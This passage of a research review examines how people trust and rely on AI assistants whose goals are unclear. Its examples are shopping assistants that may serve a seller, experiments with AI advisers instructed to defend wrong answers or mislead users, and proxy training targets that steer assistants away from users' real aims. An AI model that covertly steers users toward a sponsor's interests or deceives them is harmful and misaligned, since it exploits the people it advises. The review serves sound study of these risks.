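Nguyen (2026), in *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, registered a trial that varies ambiguity while holding the advice fixed, although the ambiguity concerns the AI system's accuracy rather than its goals. All participants estimate the calories in the same three photographed meals, see the same AI estimates and then revise their own. Before they start, 125 participants read that the system was accurate (within 15 per cent of the true figure) in 80 of 100 test cases. Another 125 read that it was accurate in between 65 and 95 of 100 cases, and that no more precise figure is available. A control group of 50 reads nothing about accuracy.

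Nguyen predicts that seeing a range will change how much people rely on the system, even though the middle of the range is 80 and people who care only about expected accuracy should rely on it equally in both groups. In Nguyen's model, people weigh the worst and best ends of a range according to how much they dislike ambiguity. Someone who puts 80 per cent of the weight on the worst case would treat "65 to 95" as 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 95 = 71, and so rely on the system less than someone who read "80". If 80 per cent of the weight were on the best case instead, they would treat it as 89 and rely on the system more. These reactions could cancel out on average, so Nguyen also measures each participant's attitude to ambiguity with a paid task involving one urn of known contents and one of unknown contents.

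The registry entry of 31 August 2026 lists the trial as in development, with an end date of 31 December 2026, and contains no results. A null result would not settle much, because Nguyen says the design can detect the predicted pattern but cannot rule it out. Nguyen also says that both statements are true, but it is unclear how both can be, because one group reads that nothing more precise than the range is available while the other reads a more precise figure.

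Nguyen's trial did not vary the assistant's goal, and Jones and colleagues changed the advice along with the objective, so neither study isolates the effect of goal ambiguity. An experiment that did could borrow much of Nguyen's design. Goals can't be averaged as accuracy can, because nothing lies halfway between serving the student and serving a seller, but the share of assistants loyal to the student can be. Researchers could assign each student an assistant at random from a pool of 100. They would tell one group that 80 are loyal and 20 work for a seller, and another group that between 65 and 95 are loyal.

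The researchers would then compare students who had received the same recommendation, "choose A". As in the earlier calculation, a perfect reasoner in either group who expects 80 loyal assistants should be 77 per cent confident in A, so a difference in reliance between the groups would reflect the vagueness about goals. The researchers could tell a third group which kind of assistant each student had. These students' confidence in A should also average 77 per cent, but unlike the others, they could rely more on the loyal assistants.

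### Asking people about trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked participants after each of 30 problems how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task, on a scale from 0 to 10. The question is short enough to repeat, so it can track trust as it rises and falls. They acknowledge that it captures trust in the system's performance. They also describe a longer questionnaire, Trust in Automation, which covers six aspects of trust, including reliability and the developers' intentions. Averaging the answers would hide the distinction that matters for goal ambiguity, because a student who thinks the shop's assistant is accurate but self-interested could give it the same average score as one who thinks it is well-meaning but inept.

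To measure beliefs about an assistant's goals, a questionnaire needs items on benevolence. An item based on Mayer and colleagues' definition might read "This assistant would tell me if a cheaper laptop suited me better", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). This item still doesn't measure ambiguity, because a participant who answers 4 may think the assistant is moderately benevolent or may have no idea how benevolent it is.

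A method from Nguyen's trial may solve this problem. Participants estimate how many of 100 tasks the system would answer correctly, giving a lowest number, a highest number and a best guess. They earn money if the system's verified accuracy falls within their range, but they earn less for a wider range. The width therefore measures their uncertainty. To measure uncertainty about goals, researchers could ask participants in how many of 100 recommendations the assistant would put the student's interests before the shop's.

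Jones and colleagues asked about goals more directly. At the end of the session, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that the adviser's wrong statements were errors, and how likely it was that the adviser had instructions to mislead. For the adviser that had been wrong in all of the first four conversations, the average ratings were 5.7 for error and 5.9 for instruction, even though participants had learned the right answer after each conversation. Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice. That may be a little harsh, because the participants didn't have much evidence. An adviser that guessed at random on four two-option questions would get them all wrong one time in 16, and one that shared popular misconceptions would do so more often.

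### Measuring what people do with the advice

To measure reliance, researchers usually have participants answer a question alone, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used this procedure. The simplest measure is the switch rate, which is the share of disagreements in which the user adopts the AI's answer. For example, a student disagrees with an assistant on 20 two-option questions, 14 of which the assistant answers correctly. She switches to its answer on 10 of those 14 and on 3 of the other 6, so her switch rate is 13 out of 20, or 65 per cent. This rate does not distinguish her switches to correct answers from her switches to wrong ones.

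Srinivasan and Thomason therefore count the assistant's right and wrong answers separately. By their definitions, the student's overreliance is 3 out of 6, or 50 per cent, and her underreliance is 4 out of 14, or about 29 per cent. Raees and Papangelis instead divide by all 20 disagreements, which gives 15 per cent overreliance and 20 per cent underreliance. The choice of denominator changes whether her main problem appears to be overreliance or underreliance, so anyone comparing experiments needs to check it.

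A switch rate also depends on how sure people were to begin with. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance that a participant would have switched anyway as (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. In one experiment, participants were very unsure of their answers to the final questions and followed the always-wrong adviser on 61 per cent of them, compared with an average chance rate of 40 per cent. In another, they were almost certain of their answers and followed the always-wrong adviser only 21 per cent of the time, but the chance rate was about 3 per cent. The excess over chance was 21 percentage points in the first experiment and 18 in the second, and only the first was statistically significant.

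When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a student plans to spend 600 euros, is advised to spend 1,000 and settles on 700, she has moved 100 of the possible 400 euros, which gives a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The ratio becomes unreliable when the advice is close to the initial estimate. If she had started at 990 euros and ended at 1,020, her weight would be 3. Nguyen's main analysis avoids this problem by estimating how strongly final estimates depend on initial estimates and on the advice, then dividing the advice's effect by the sum of the two.

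Belief shift measures changes in confidence, including those too small to make a participant switch answers. Jones and colleagues use a scale from −100, for certainty in the opposite answer, to +100, for certainty in the adviser's answer, and halve the change. A participant who goes from 40 per cent confidence in her own answer to 60 per cent confidence in the adviser's moves from −40 to +60, a change of 100 points and so a belief shift of 50. The result depends heavily on how far a participant's confidence can still move towards the adviser's answer. In the early conversations of one experiment, confidence shifted 53 points towards the adviser's answer when participants had disagreed with it, and 8 points away from it when they had already agreed.

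These choices have no consequences for participants unless researchers tie payment to them. Nguyen pays participants according to the accuracy of their final estimates, and Srinivasan and Thomason paid 10 cents for each correct final decision. In research on goals, payment also gives participants a goal against which researchers can score the advice. If a participant earns more for choosing a laptop under 1.5 kilograms, an assistant that persuades her to choose a heavier one has clearly given her bad advice.

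To measure whether people notice steering, researchers can have them reread a conversation and flag any turn that seemed to serve somebody else's interests. Scoring the flags requires an independent judgement of which turns did so, which may be hard to obtain. When two members of Jones's team separately coded conversations for persuasion tactics, they agreed moderately to very well on most tactics but poorly on whether a statement was misleading (kappa = 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Writing the steering turns in advance and inserting them at known points is probably easier.

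### Catching more errors without judging better

The number of errors people catch is a poor measure on its own, because someone who rejects every answer catches every error. Signal detection theory separates people's ability to distinguish right and wrong answers from their general readiness to reject answers. Suppose an assistant answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a user judges its answers before and after reading a warning about the assistant.

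| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 30) | 12 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected (of 70) | 7 | 21 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 75 | 67 |
| d′ | 1.03 | 0.78 |

The theory assumes that every answer arouses some suspicion, that wrong answers arouse more of it on average, and that the user rejects any answer whose suspicion exceeds a threshold. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong answers and for right ones, in standard deviations. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both cases, then

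d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

where z converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Before the warning, d′ is z(0.40) − z(0.10) = −0.253 + 1.282 = 1.03. Afterwards it is z(0.60) − z(0.30) = 0.253 + 0.524 = 0.78.

After the warning, the user catches 50% more errors but is worse at telling wrong answers from right ones. She makes fewer correct decisions than the 70 she would make by accepting every answer. If the warning had only lowered her threshold for rejecting answers and left d′ at 1.03, she would have caught the same 18 errors while rejecting about 15 right answers instead of 21.

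This warning prevents 6 wrong acceptances but causes 14 wrong rejections, so an experiment that reported only the errors caught would overstate its benefit. The warning is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than 14/6, or about 2.3, times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is plausible for a laptop that the student cannot return, but not for a spelling correction.

### When trust and reliance come apart

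In Jones and colleagues' study, participants who had seen the adviser fail four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet followed its advice on 61 per cent of final questions. However, they gave the rating after the final question, when some had just seen the adviser fail again. Both figures are group averages, so the people who gave the lowest ratings may not be the ones who followed the advice.

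In another of their experiments, participants never learned the right answers. They followed the always-wrong adviser on 89 per cent of final questions and the always-right one on 90 per cent. On a seven-point scale of how often the adviser said incorrect things, they gave the always-wrong one 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0. They had therefore noticed some difference, but it had no detectable effect on what they did on the final question.

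Srinivasan and Thomason found a much closer connection. They sorted decisions by the trust score that the participant had last reported, and calculated the switch rate at each level of trust. The correlation between trust and switch rate was about 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the task. Doctors in their study accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, and 8 per cent when it was lower. But averaging within each level of trust removes scatter, so the correlation across individual decisions could be considerably weaker. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from features of the interactions, they couldn't accurately identify the moments of high and low trust.

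Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science about human and AI help with their studies. The students said they trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They distrusted AI but used it heavily because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One called it "terrible at math" but said it was the only option at two in the morning. The study relies on eight volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, so it can illustrate this pattern but not show how common or strong it is.

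Trust seems to guide reliance mainly when the alternatives are equally easy and attractive, which would reconcile these findings. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants were given advice and only had to accept or reject it, so little besides trust could affect the decision. Pal and colleagues' students were choosing whom to consult, and asking a person could be embarrassing. The participants who so often followed Jones and colleagues' always-wrong adviser were unsure of their own answers, so relying on themselves was not much better than guessing. A student may therefore doubt the motives of a shop's AI assistant but follow its advice because she has nobody else to ask. Researchers could wrongly conclude that she had no doubts if they measured only her reliance, or that she was safe from bad advice if they measured only her trust.

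### What can go wrong in an experiment

A manipulation may fail to change the intended belief, or may change others too. Nguyen's design works only if the range makes participants less certain of the system's accuracy without making the statement less clear. If ratings of both certainty and clarity fall, the range has confused people, and the results need a different interpretation. An experiment on goals would need the same check and a question about the assistant's competence, because students who learn that a seller built the assistant may decide that it is badly built.

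Manipulations can also fail because the assistant doesn't follow its instructions. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues' AI adviser gave up its position in 8 per cent of the conversations in which it had instructions to defend a wrong answer. On a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, it did so 54 per cent of the time. Among participants who had disagreed with the adviser, 71 per cent changed their minds to agree with it when it kept its position, compared with 8 per cent when it gave up. Researchers who don't check whether an assistant is pursuing its hidden objective may conclude that users resisted its influence when it had actually failed to steer them.

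Asking about motives can create the suspicion that researchers want to measure. A student who has never wondered who pays for an assistant will start wondering when asked. Jones and colleagues left their question about deliberate misleading until the end, so it could not affect earlier choices, but the answers were retrospective. They also told participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception, and urged them in the instructions to think critically. If this had any effect, it probably made participants warier than ordinary users, which makes their readiness to follow bad advice more worrying. Researchers could test whether the question itself changes behaviour by asking only a random half of participants about motives early.

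Low stakes in experiments may increase overreliance. Jones and colleagues offered no reward for accuracy, and they say they cannot tell whether people would judge the advice better if more depended on it. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people overrely less when a correct answer matters more to them, for example when they want to avoid sending an unprofessional email to their boss. Many experiments also use participants and systems unlike those outside the laboratory. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used people without relevant expertise and 7 used simulated AI.

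Sessions are also often short. Conversations in Jones and colleagues' first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and beliefs were measured immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted. Five brief conversations also give users little chance to notice that an assistant consistently favors one sponsor. Someone who shops with the same assistant for a year might notice this preference or might stop checking for it.

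### What conversation logs can add

Conversation logs avoid some of these problems, because the people in them had their own reasons for asking and no researcher had prompted them to be suspicious. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7 per cent of those cases, the user either checked the answer by asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?", or challenged it by disputing or correcting it.

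This scrutiny varied widely. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned roughly 70 per cent of answers or more. Heavy scrutiny was more common in conversations that began with a request for technical help than in those about writing. An experiment that gives everybody the same few questions could easily miss this variation. Users also often seem to have had little to check. About 32 per cent of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 per cent contained a web address. The software that detected these appeals was wrong about a third of the time in a small audit, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

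Biswas and Lin could see from the logs only what people typed, not whether they clicked on a source, looked elsewhere or privately distrusted the answer. They counted someone who silently checked the answer on another website as accepting it. They also did not establish whether the users who objected were right, so their figures measure scrutiny but not error detection. A language model did the labelling. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the cases it had marked as checking or challenging, but nobody measured how many it had missed. The conversations came from people who had chosen to share them.

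Logs are even weaker evidence about goals. When a user asks "Are you sure?", the same system that gave the answer responds, which is of limited use if that system serves a seller's interests. Researchers also cannot assign goals to assistants in conversations that have already happened. They could compare how often users challenged shopping advice before and after a provider introduced advertising, but the advice might have changed at the same time.

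## What users believe about an assistant's motives

A student who assumes that a laptop assistant is impartial has no doubt about its goal, although she may be wrong. The number of people who experience goal ambiguity therefore depends on what people assume when nobody has told them an assistant's goal.

### Assumptions people start with

Many people seem to expect machines to be neutral. *Responsible (use of) AI* (Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work by Madhavan and Wiegmann showing that people tend to think about machines in terms of performance and about other people in terms of relationships, and that they expect a machine to behave the same way every time. Someone with this outlook will wonder whether an assistant gets its prices right but may never wonder whose interests it serves. An earlier review by Lyons and colleagues describes interviews in which only about a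 third of workers regarded a technology they considered intelligent as a teammate rather than a tool, and people don't normally think about a tool's motives. The computer science students whom Pal and colleagues interviewed may have thought similarly, since AI appealed to them partly because it would not judge them.

A machine can be neutral in the sense that it has no selfish aims, or in the sense that its advice favours nobody. A pocket calculator is neutral in both senses. A shop's ranking formula that rewards high profit margins is neutral only in the first, because its advice favours the shop. A user who infers the second kind of neutrality from the first can easily miss the mistake, because the premise is true.

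People can also see motives where there are none. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, cite an experiment by Heider and Simmel in which participants watched an animation of moving shapes and spontaneously described one of them as a bully. An assistant that writes in the first person and asks about the user's day gives people far more cues from which to infer motives than a moving shape does.

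The suspicion that an assistant serves its makers differs from these because it is about a company. Recent questionnaires treat the company and the assistant separately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes the statement that the system "was developed to act in my (or the users') best interest", which is about the developer. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) includes questions about whether AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind and whether they are honest about what they are trying to do. A student could reasonably answer the two differently if she thinks a greedy company has built an assistant that happens to give fair advice.

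There is little evidence that users hold this suspicion without prompting. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots to search for information, 31 participants said that they distrust chatbots by default and 19 said that they trust them. The other 149 did not mention trust. One participant who trusted them said, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it", while a sceptic said that chatbots "were mostly wrong". The first comment is about habit and the second is about accuracy, and neither mentions a company's interests. People who say nothing about trust may still be suspicious, but these answers suggest that motives are not the first thing users think of.

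### Telling people that a chatbot cares or manipulates

Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu, Ed Finn and Pattie Maes published the main experiment on stated motives in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked with a mental health support chatbot for about half an hour to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend, then rated the chatbot and the experience.

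Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. They told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it was benevolent and cared about the user's well-being, and the third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) reports that the malicious chatbot's supposed aim was to get users to buy its service, so this description amounted to a conflict of interest. Half of each group talked to a chatbot that ran on GPT-3, a large language model, and the other half talked to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. The descriptions were unrelated to how either program worked.

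Afterwards, 88 per cent of the "caring" group believed that the chatbot was empathetic, and 79 per cent of the "no motives" group believed that it was neutral. Only 44 per cent of the "manipulative" group believed what they had been told. Axios puts this last figure at 24 per cent and mentions only the GPT-3 chatbot. Both figures could be right if the lower one excludes the ELIZA users, but then about 64 per cent of the ELIZA users must have believed the description. On either figure, most people who were told that the chatbot was manipulative did not believe it.

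The researchers offer two explanations. One is that people look for the good in an AI system as they do in other people. The other, from Liu, is that a negative description makes people suspicious, so they form their own opinion instead of adopting the one they were given. Her account in The Tech (2023), MIT's student newspaper, partly supports the second explanation. She said that participants who had heard the manipulative description "disbelieved the AI", yet many of them did not name manipulation when the researchers asked about its motive. A warning about motives can apparently lower trust even in people who reject the motive it describes.

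Another explanation is that the chatbot wasn't trying to sell anything. Participants who spent half an hour waiting for a sales pitch and never heard one had good reason to dismiss the description. The 44 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that people would disbelieve a true warning about an assistant that was trying to sell them something.

Participants who had heard that the chatbot cared also rated its mental health advice more highly. ASU News' *Friend or foe?* (2023), from Finn's university, quotes the paper's title, which states that such priming can increase perceived trustworthiness, empathy and effectiveness. The increase in perceived effectiveness matters most for goal ambiguity, because a description of the chatbot's motives changed people's opinion of how well it did its job, although motives and performance are logically separate.

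The effects were larger for GPT-3 than for ELIZA, and the conversations may help explain why. People who believed the chatbot cared wrote to it more positively than people who thought it manipulative, and its answers matched their tone. The gap between the groups widened as the conversation went on. Users' beliefs about the chatbot's motives therefore partly shaped the answers that seemed to confirm those beliefs.

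This feedback makes the result harder to interpret, because the groups used the same chatbots but had different conversations. People who received warmer answers may have been right to rate them more highly. Some of the difference in ratings could come from what the chatbot wrote, and some from how people read it. Researchers could separate the two by showing new participants the finished transcripts with the descriptions swapped. If a transcript from the "caring" group still got better ratings when readers thought the chatbot was manipulative, the conversation itself would account for part of the effect.

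Newer studies often vary an assistant's manner instead of describing its motive, which is closer to ordinary use, where people notice the tone but few read a statement of intent. A friendly tone doesn't reliably suggest goodwill. In *The Decision to Verify*, only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth. Three liked it, one of whom said that its enthusiasm, together with the information behind its sources, had won their trust. The other four saw it as a drawback, including one who complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". Seven comments are too few to show how common either reaction is.

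### Robots that state their intentions

Joseph Lyons and colleagues have studied stated motives in security robots, which can use force against people. In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), 320 people watched a video of a robot that checked three visitors' credentials, let in those it verified, and sent the others back to a checkpoint. It also used a nonlethal weapon on one visitor, an actor working with the researchers. The researchers varied the robot's reliability and which of four social intentions it had.

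The robot's reliability affected both how trustworthy viewers thought it was and how willing they were to make themselves vulnerable to it. The only reported effect of its stated intention was on perceived trustworthiness. Lyons and colleagues add in their review that a robot with a stated willingness to sacrifice itself for people scored higher on benevolence and integrity than robots with other stated intentions.

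In a second experiment, *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (2022), stated intention did affect trust. The 340 participants trusted a security robot more when its stated intention was benevolent than when it was self-protective. The researchers also varied how much authority the robot had to make its own decisions, and the intention seemed to matter most when the robot could decide whether to act on it.

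Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues explain this with an imagined rescue robot. It finds a victim, says it wants to help, and then drives past because it has to follow a programmed route. The victim has no reason to value the statement, even if it was sincere in whatever sense a robot's statement can be. This problem is less common among people because we usually assume someone who wants to help is free to try.

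The same reasoning applies to a shopping assistant. Suppose a shop's assistant tells the student it wants to find her the best laptop, but it can recommend only the four models in stock, and the one that suits her is not among them. Its stated motive might be true and still be of little use to her. An assistant that can search every shop, negotiate and place the order has much more room to act on good intentions, but also on bad ones. If the finding about robots carries over, people will give stated motives more weight as assistants gain discretion, which is also when a false statement could do them more harm.

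Users may be little swayed by the intentions a machine states after acting badly. Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues describe an experiment by Schelble and others in which an AI teammate had orders to avoid collateral damage in an air strike but caused a great deal of it. Neither an apology nor a denial repaired people's trust. Reasons worked better in a study of a robot that departed from its operator's plan. When the robot explained the departure by what it had observed, people's trust fell less, and their opinion of its ability did not fall. The comparison is rough because the two machines did different kinds of wrong, but users can often check what a machine observed, which is rarely true of its good intentions.

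### Judging motives by results

People who aren't told an assistant's motive have to infer it from what happens to them. Gurney and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which people searched locations with a simulated robot. The robot entered each location first and recommended whether to put on protective gear. Anyone who entered a dangerous location without gear died in the game, but putting on gear took time. In the first data set, 199 people each made 24 choices, and in the second, 159 people each made 45.

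The robot's mistakes followed a script, so everyone who worked with the same version received the same good and bad recommendations in the same order. Afterwards they rated statements such as "The robot is concerned about my welfare" from 1 to 7. People who had made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent, even after the researchers controlled for the robot's version and how often each person followed its advice. Their success should not have affected these ratings, because the robot's behavior did not depend on it. Each additional correct choice was associated with a rating 0.13 points higher in the first data set and 0.10 points higher in the second.

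Combining the regression's estimated effects of correct choices and of following advice also gives separate estimates for following good and bad recommendations, because following a good recommendation makes a choice correct and following a bad one makes it wrong.

| Change in rated benevolence | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| Following one more good recommendation | +0.08 | −0.02 |
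| Following one more bad recommendation | −0.17 | −0.22 |

These estimates are rough, especially for the first data set, where the effect of following advice was not statistically significant. But in both data sets, following bad advice lowered the rating more than following good advice raised it. People who were harmed by trusting the robot apparently thought worse of its character. Dying in the game is a fair reason to doubt the robot's sensors, but not its goodwill, because the robot gave everyone the same recommendation.

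Gurney and colleagues suggest that people may have projected their own mood onto the robot, or found it more comfortable to blame the robot than themselves. We cannot tell from the data which explanation is right, because the original experiments were designed to study something else. They also did not randomly assign participants to do well or badly, so some other trait could have produced both better choices and higher benevolence ratings. The effect was modest, as adding people's choices to the analysis explained a further 5 to 9 per cent of the variation in those ratings.

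In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee (2024) randomly gave half of 238 participants favourable predictions about their future as investors and the other half unfavourable ones. All the predictions were fictitious. Participants rated the favourable predictions as more valid, reliable, useful and personal. Lee did not test beliefs about motives, but the result makes it more plausible that a pleasant outcome can improve people's opinion of its source.

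A student may therefore learn very little from her own experience about whose interests her laptop assistant serves. In the earlier example, model A was the better laptop for 100 of the 200 students with a selling assistant, and those 100 could easily conclude that the assistant served their interests. A loyal assistant would recommend the wrong laptop to 80 of its 800 students, who might suspect it of working for the manufacturer. Students who compared their experiences would disagree about the same assistant, and each could point to a real laptop as evidence.

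### Whether stated motives change reliance

Most of these studies measured what people thought or what they said they would do. Pataranutaporn and colleagues did find a change in behaviour. People wrote differently to a chatbot they believed was caring, but writing warmly to a chatbot is not the same as following its advice. In the robot studies, people rated robots they had watched on video or read about, and did not have to obey them. A stated motive can clearly change attitudes, but it is much less certain whether it changes reliance.

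*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) offers some evidence against the idea that users' beliefs about an assistant's motives affect how much they rely on it. Participants decided whether to approve an option that experts supported, talked to an AI assistant, and then decided again. Depending on how personal and how warm the assistant's messages were, between 38 and 44 per cent switched from approval to rejection, which counted as relying on the AI over the experts. Of the types of trust the study measured, only trust in the assistant's competence predicted this reliance. People who knew more about AI also relied on it more, so education alone may not make users cautious.

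Motives may still matter. The study did not tell participants the assistant's motives, and the link between perceived competence and reliance was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). People who think an assistant is competent also tend to think well of it in other ways, and when these opinions overlap, a statistical model may attribute their shared effect to only one of them. A stated motive could also influence reliance indirectly, by changing how competent people think the assistant is. Participants who believed that the mental health chatbot cared about them thought its advice was better, and this could affect their reliance if people follow advice that they think is good.

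*Personalized to Persuade* found no sign of a similar indirect effect of warmth on reliance through trust. But a warm tone only hints at a motive, so stating the motive directly might still have an effect. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same written advice, which would also prevent the feedback that made the mental health conversations diverge.

### What "no motives" leaves open

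A provider that tells users its assistant has no motives may not convince all of them. In the mental health experiment, 79 per cent of those who were told this accepted it, but about one in five still attributed some motive to the chatbot. It is also unclear how much the statement changed people's beliefs, because every participant was told something about the chatbot's motives. Liu said that the researchers had chosen descriptions to match the most common perceptions of AI, so many participants may already have thought that the chatbot was neutral.

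Goal ambiguity would remain even if a student choosing a laptop fully accepted the statement "This assistant has no motives." The statement can be true of a program that ranks laptops by the shop's profit, and it leaves open who gains from the ranking. The student may then make her own assumption, most likely that advice without a motive must be impartial. If the ranking was designed to benefit the shop, she would have replaced her uncertainty with a false belief.

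Researchers could test how often people are misled by the statement that an assistant has no motives. After reading this about a shop's assistant, people could say who they think earns more if they follow its advice, and how sure they are. If most answered "nobody", the statement would be misleading them despite being literally true. If most answered "the shop", they would have understood that a machine without motives can still serve somebody's interests. Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues consider it unsettled whether people will attribute an AI system's helpful behaviour to benevolence or simply to its programming. Attributing it to programming is safer for users, because it may prompt them to ask who programmed the system.

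## When the assistant pursues a different target from the user's

Users can't tell what an assistant pursues just from knowing that its makers mean well. Companies often can't measure what they want an assistant to achieve, so they train it on something they can measure. When the two differ, the assistant pursues the one it was trained on.

### How a stand-in replaces the real aim

Suppose a retailer sincerely wants its customers to be happy with their laptops for years. It can't wait years to find out, so it sets its assistant to recommend the models that customers return least often within 30 days. Buyers return 4 per cent of model D, whose hinge is stiff but lasts, and 2 per cent of model E, whose hinge feels smooth but breaks in the second year. The assistant recommends E. The return rate is a stand-in target, a measurable quantity used in place of an aim that is hard to measure. The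 retailer's stated goal is lasting satisfaction, but the operative objective is a low return rate.

Using the return rate was reasonable, since most bad laptops probably do come back quickly, but it also determines which of the assistant's mistakes go uncorrected. If buyers could feel the weak hinge in the first month, they would return model E and the assistant would stop recommending it. The return rate therefore mostly misses faults that buyers miss too, at least until it is too late to return the laptop.

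### An adviser that weighs safety and speed differently

An assistant can also depart from the user's goal by weighing the same considerations differently from the user. Bhat and Shi (2023) studied this using a simulated search mission in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*. Participants guided a soldier through 40 buildings, some of which contained gunmen. At each building, a drone reported the chance of a threat, and a software adviser recommended either sending in an armoured robot or going in without it. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds, while a soldier who met a gunman without it lost five points of health.

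Reward weights express how much someone cares about health compared with time. If w is the weight on health, the reward at each building is

reward = −w × (health lost) − (1 − w) × (time lost)

In a related simulation, an injury and a robot deployment each carried a penalty of 10 before weighting. If w is the weight on health and p is the chance of a threat, the average penalty is 10wp for going in unprotected and 10(1 − w) for sending the robot, so sending it is better when p is greater than (1 − w)/w. A participant with a health weight of 0.8 should send the robot whenever the chance of a threat exceeds 25 per cent, but an adviser with a weight of 0.6 would recommend it only above 67 per cent. When the chance is 50 per cent, they disagree even though they have the same facts and neither has made a mistake.

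Bhat and Shi compared three versions of the adviser. The non-learner assumed that the participant shared its weights. The non-adaptive learner estimated the participant's weights from behaviour and used them to predict the participant's trust and choices, but still advised by its own weights, as a seller's assistant might. The adaptive learner estimated the participant's weights in the same way and adopted them. For example, someone who sends the robot into a building with a low chance of a threat probably cares a lot about health, so both learners raised their estimate of that person's health weight.

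Every participant completed one mission with each version, and the order varied. In the first experiment, with 30 students, learning started from typical weights calculated from earlier participants' choices. In the second, with 24 students, it started by treating all weights as equally likely.

| Experiment and adviser | Average trust (0–1) | Advice followed (of 40) | Intention to rely (1–7) | Team performance |
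|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, non-learner | 0.73 | 36.0 | 4.3 | 61.5 |
| 1, non-adaptive learner | 0.71 | 35.3 | 4.1 | 60.3 |
| 1, adaptive learner | 0.72 | 36.0 | 3.7 | 55.8 |
| 2, non-learner | 0.42 | 28.2 | 2.2 | 45.9 |
| 2, non-adaptive learner | 0.45 | 28.7 | 2.4 | 49.1 |
| 2, adaptive learner | 0.65 | 35.6 | 3.6 | 51.6 |

In the first experiment, the adviser's starting point was already close to what participants wanted, so there was little to adapt. The only significant difference was that participants intended to rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it less predictable. In the second experiment, participants trusted the adaptive learner more, followed it more often and felt less frustrated with it.

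They also thought they had performed better with it, but their actual performance, which combined remaining health and time according to each participant's stated preferences, did not differ significantly. With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Participants seem to have coped fairly well with the mismatched advisers. They could see the drone's figure and make their own decisions, and they rejected about 12 of 40 recommendations, compared with about 4 from the adaptive learner. Some of that lower reliance was probably appropriate, because the advice suited them less well. The trust ratings are harder to interpret, because the adaptive learner agreed with participants more often and was trusted more, without a detectable improvement in results. Participants might have given just as much trust to an adviser that only predicted what they were about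 to do and recommended it.

### How low risk can hide a mismatch

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) varied the danger of the mission in a related simulation. When the adviser's weights differed from the simulated person's, trust collapsed if gunmen were common but stayed high if they were rare.

The reason is that the simulated people judged advice by looking at what was in the building and asking whether the recommendation had served them at least as well as the alternative. For example, a cautious person might have an adviser that always recommends going in unprotected. This advice saves time and looks good in an empty building, and it looks bad only when there is a gunman. If 30 per cent of buildings contain gunmen, the adviser looks right 70 per cent of the time. If 70 per cent do, it looks right only 30 per cent of the time, although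 its weights are equally unsuitable in both cases.

Judging by results can also make a well-matched adviser look bad. When the simulated person and the adviser were both extremely cautious, trust was generally low. The adviser recommended protection because of what might be inside each building, but the person saw one empty building after another and a lot of wasted time.

These results follow from the simulation's assumed rule for judging advice, although its trust parameters came from an earlier experiment with people. The chapter also reports a study of 24 students, which is evidently Bhat and Shi's second experiment, since the figures are identical. The study had gunmen in 23 of its 40 buildings, so it supports the high-risk half of the claim but does not test whether low risk hides a mismatch from real people.

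If an assistant pursues a different target from the user's, the user could build up trust in it on questions where trust matters least. Suppose an assistant's training rewards confident answers more than careful ones. It may answer a hundred easy questions about recipes and train times without showing this, and the user will then trust it on a question about mixing medicines.

### A robot that takes advantage of what people infer

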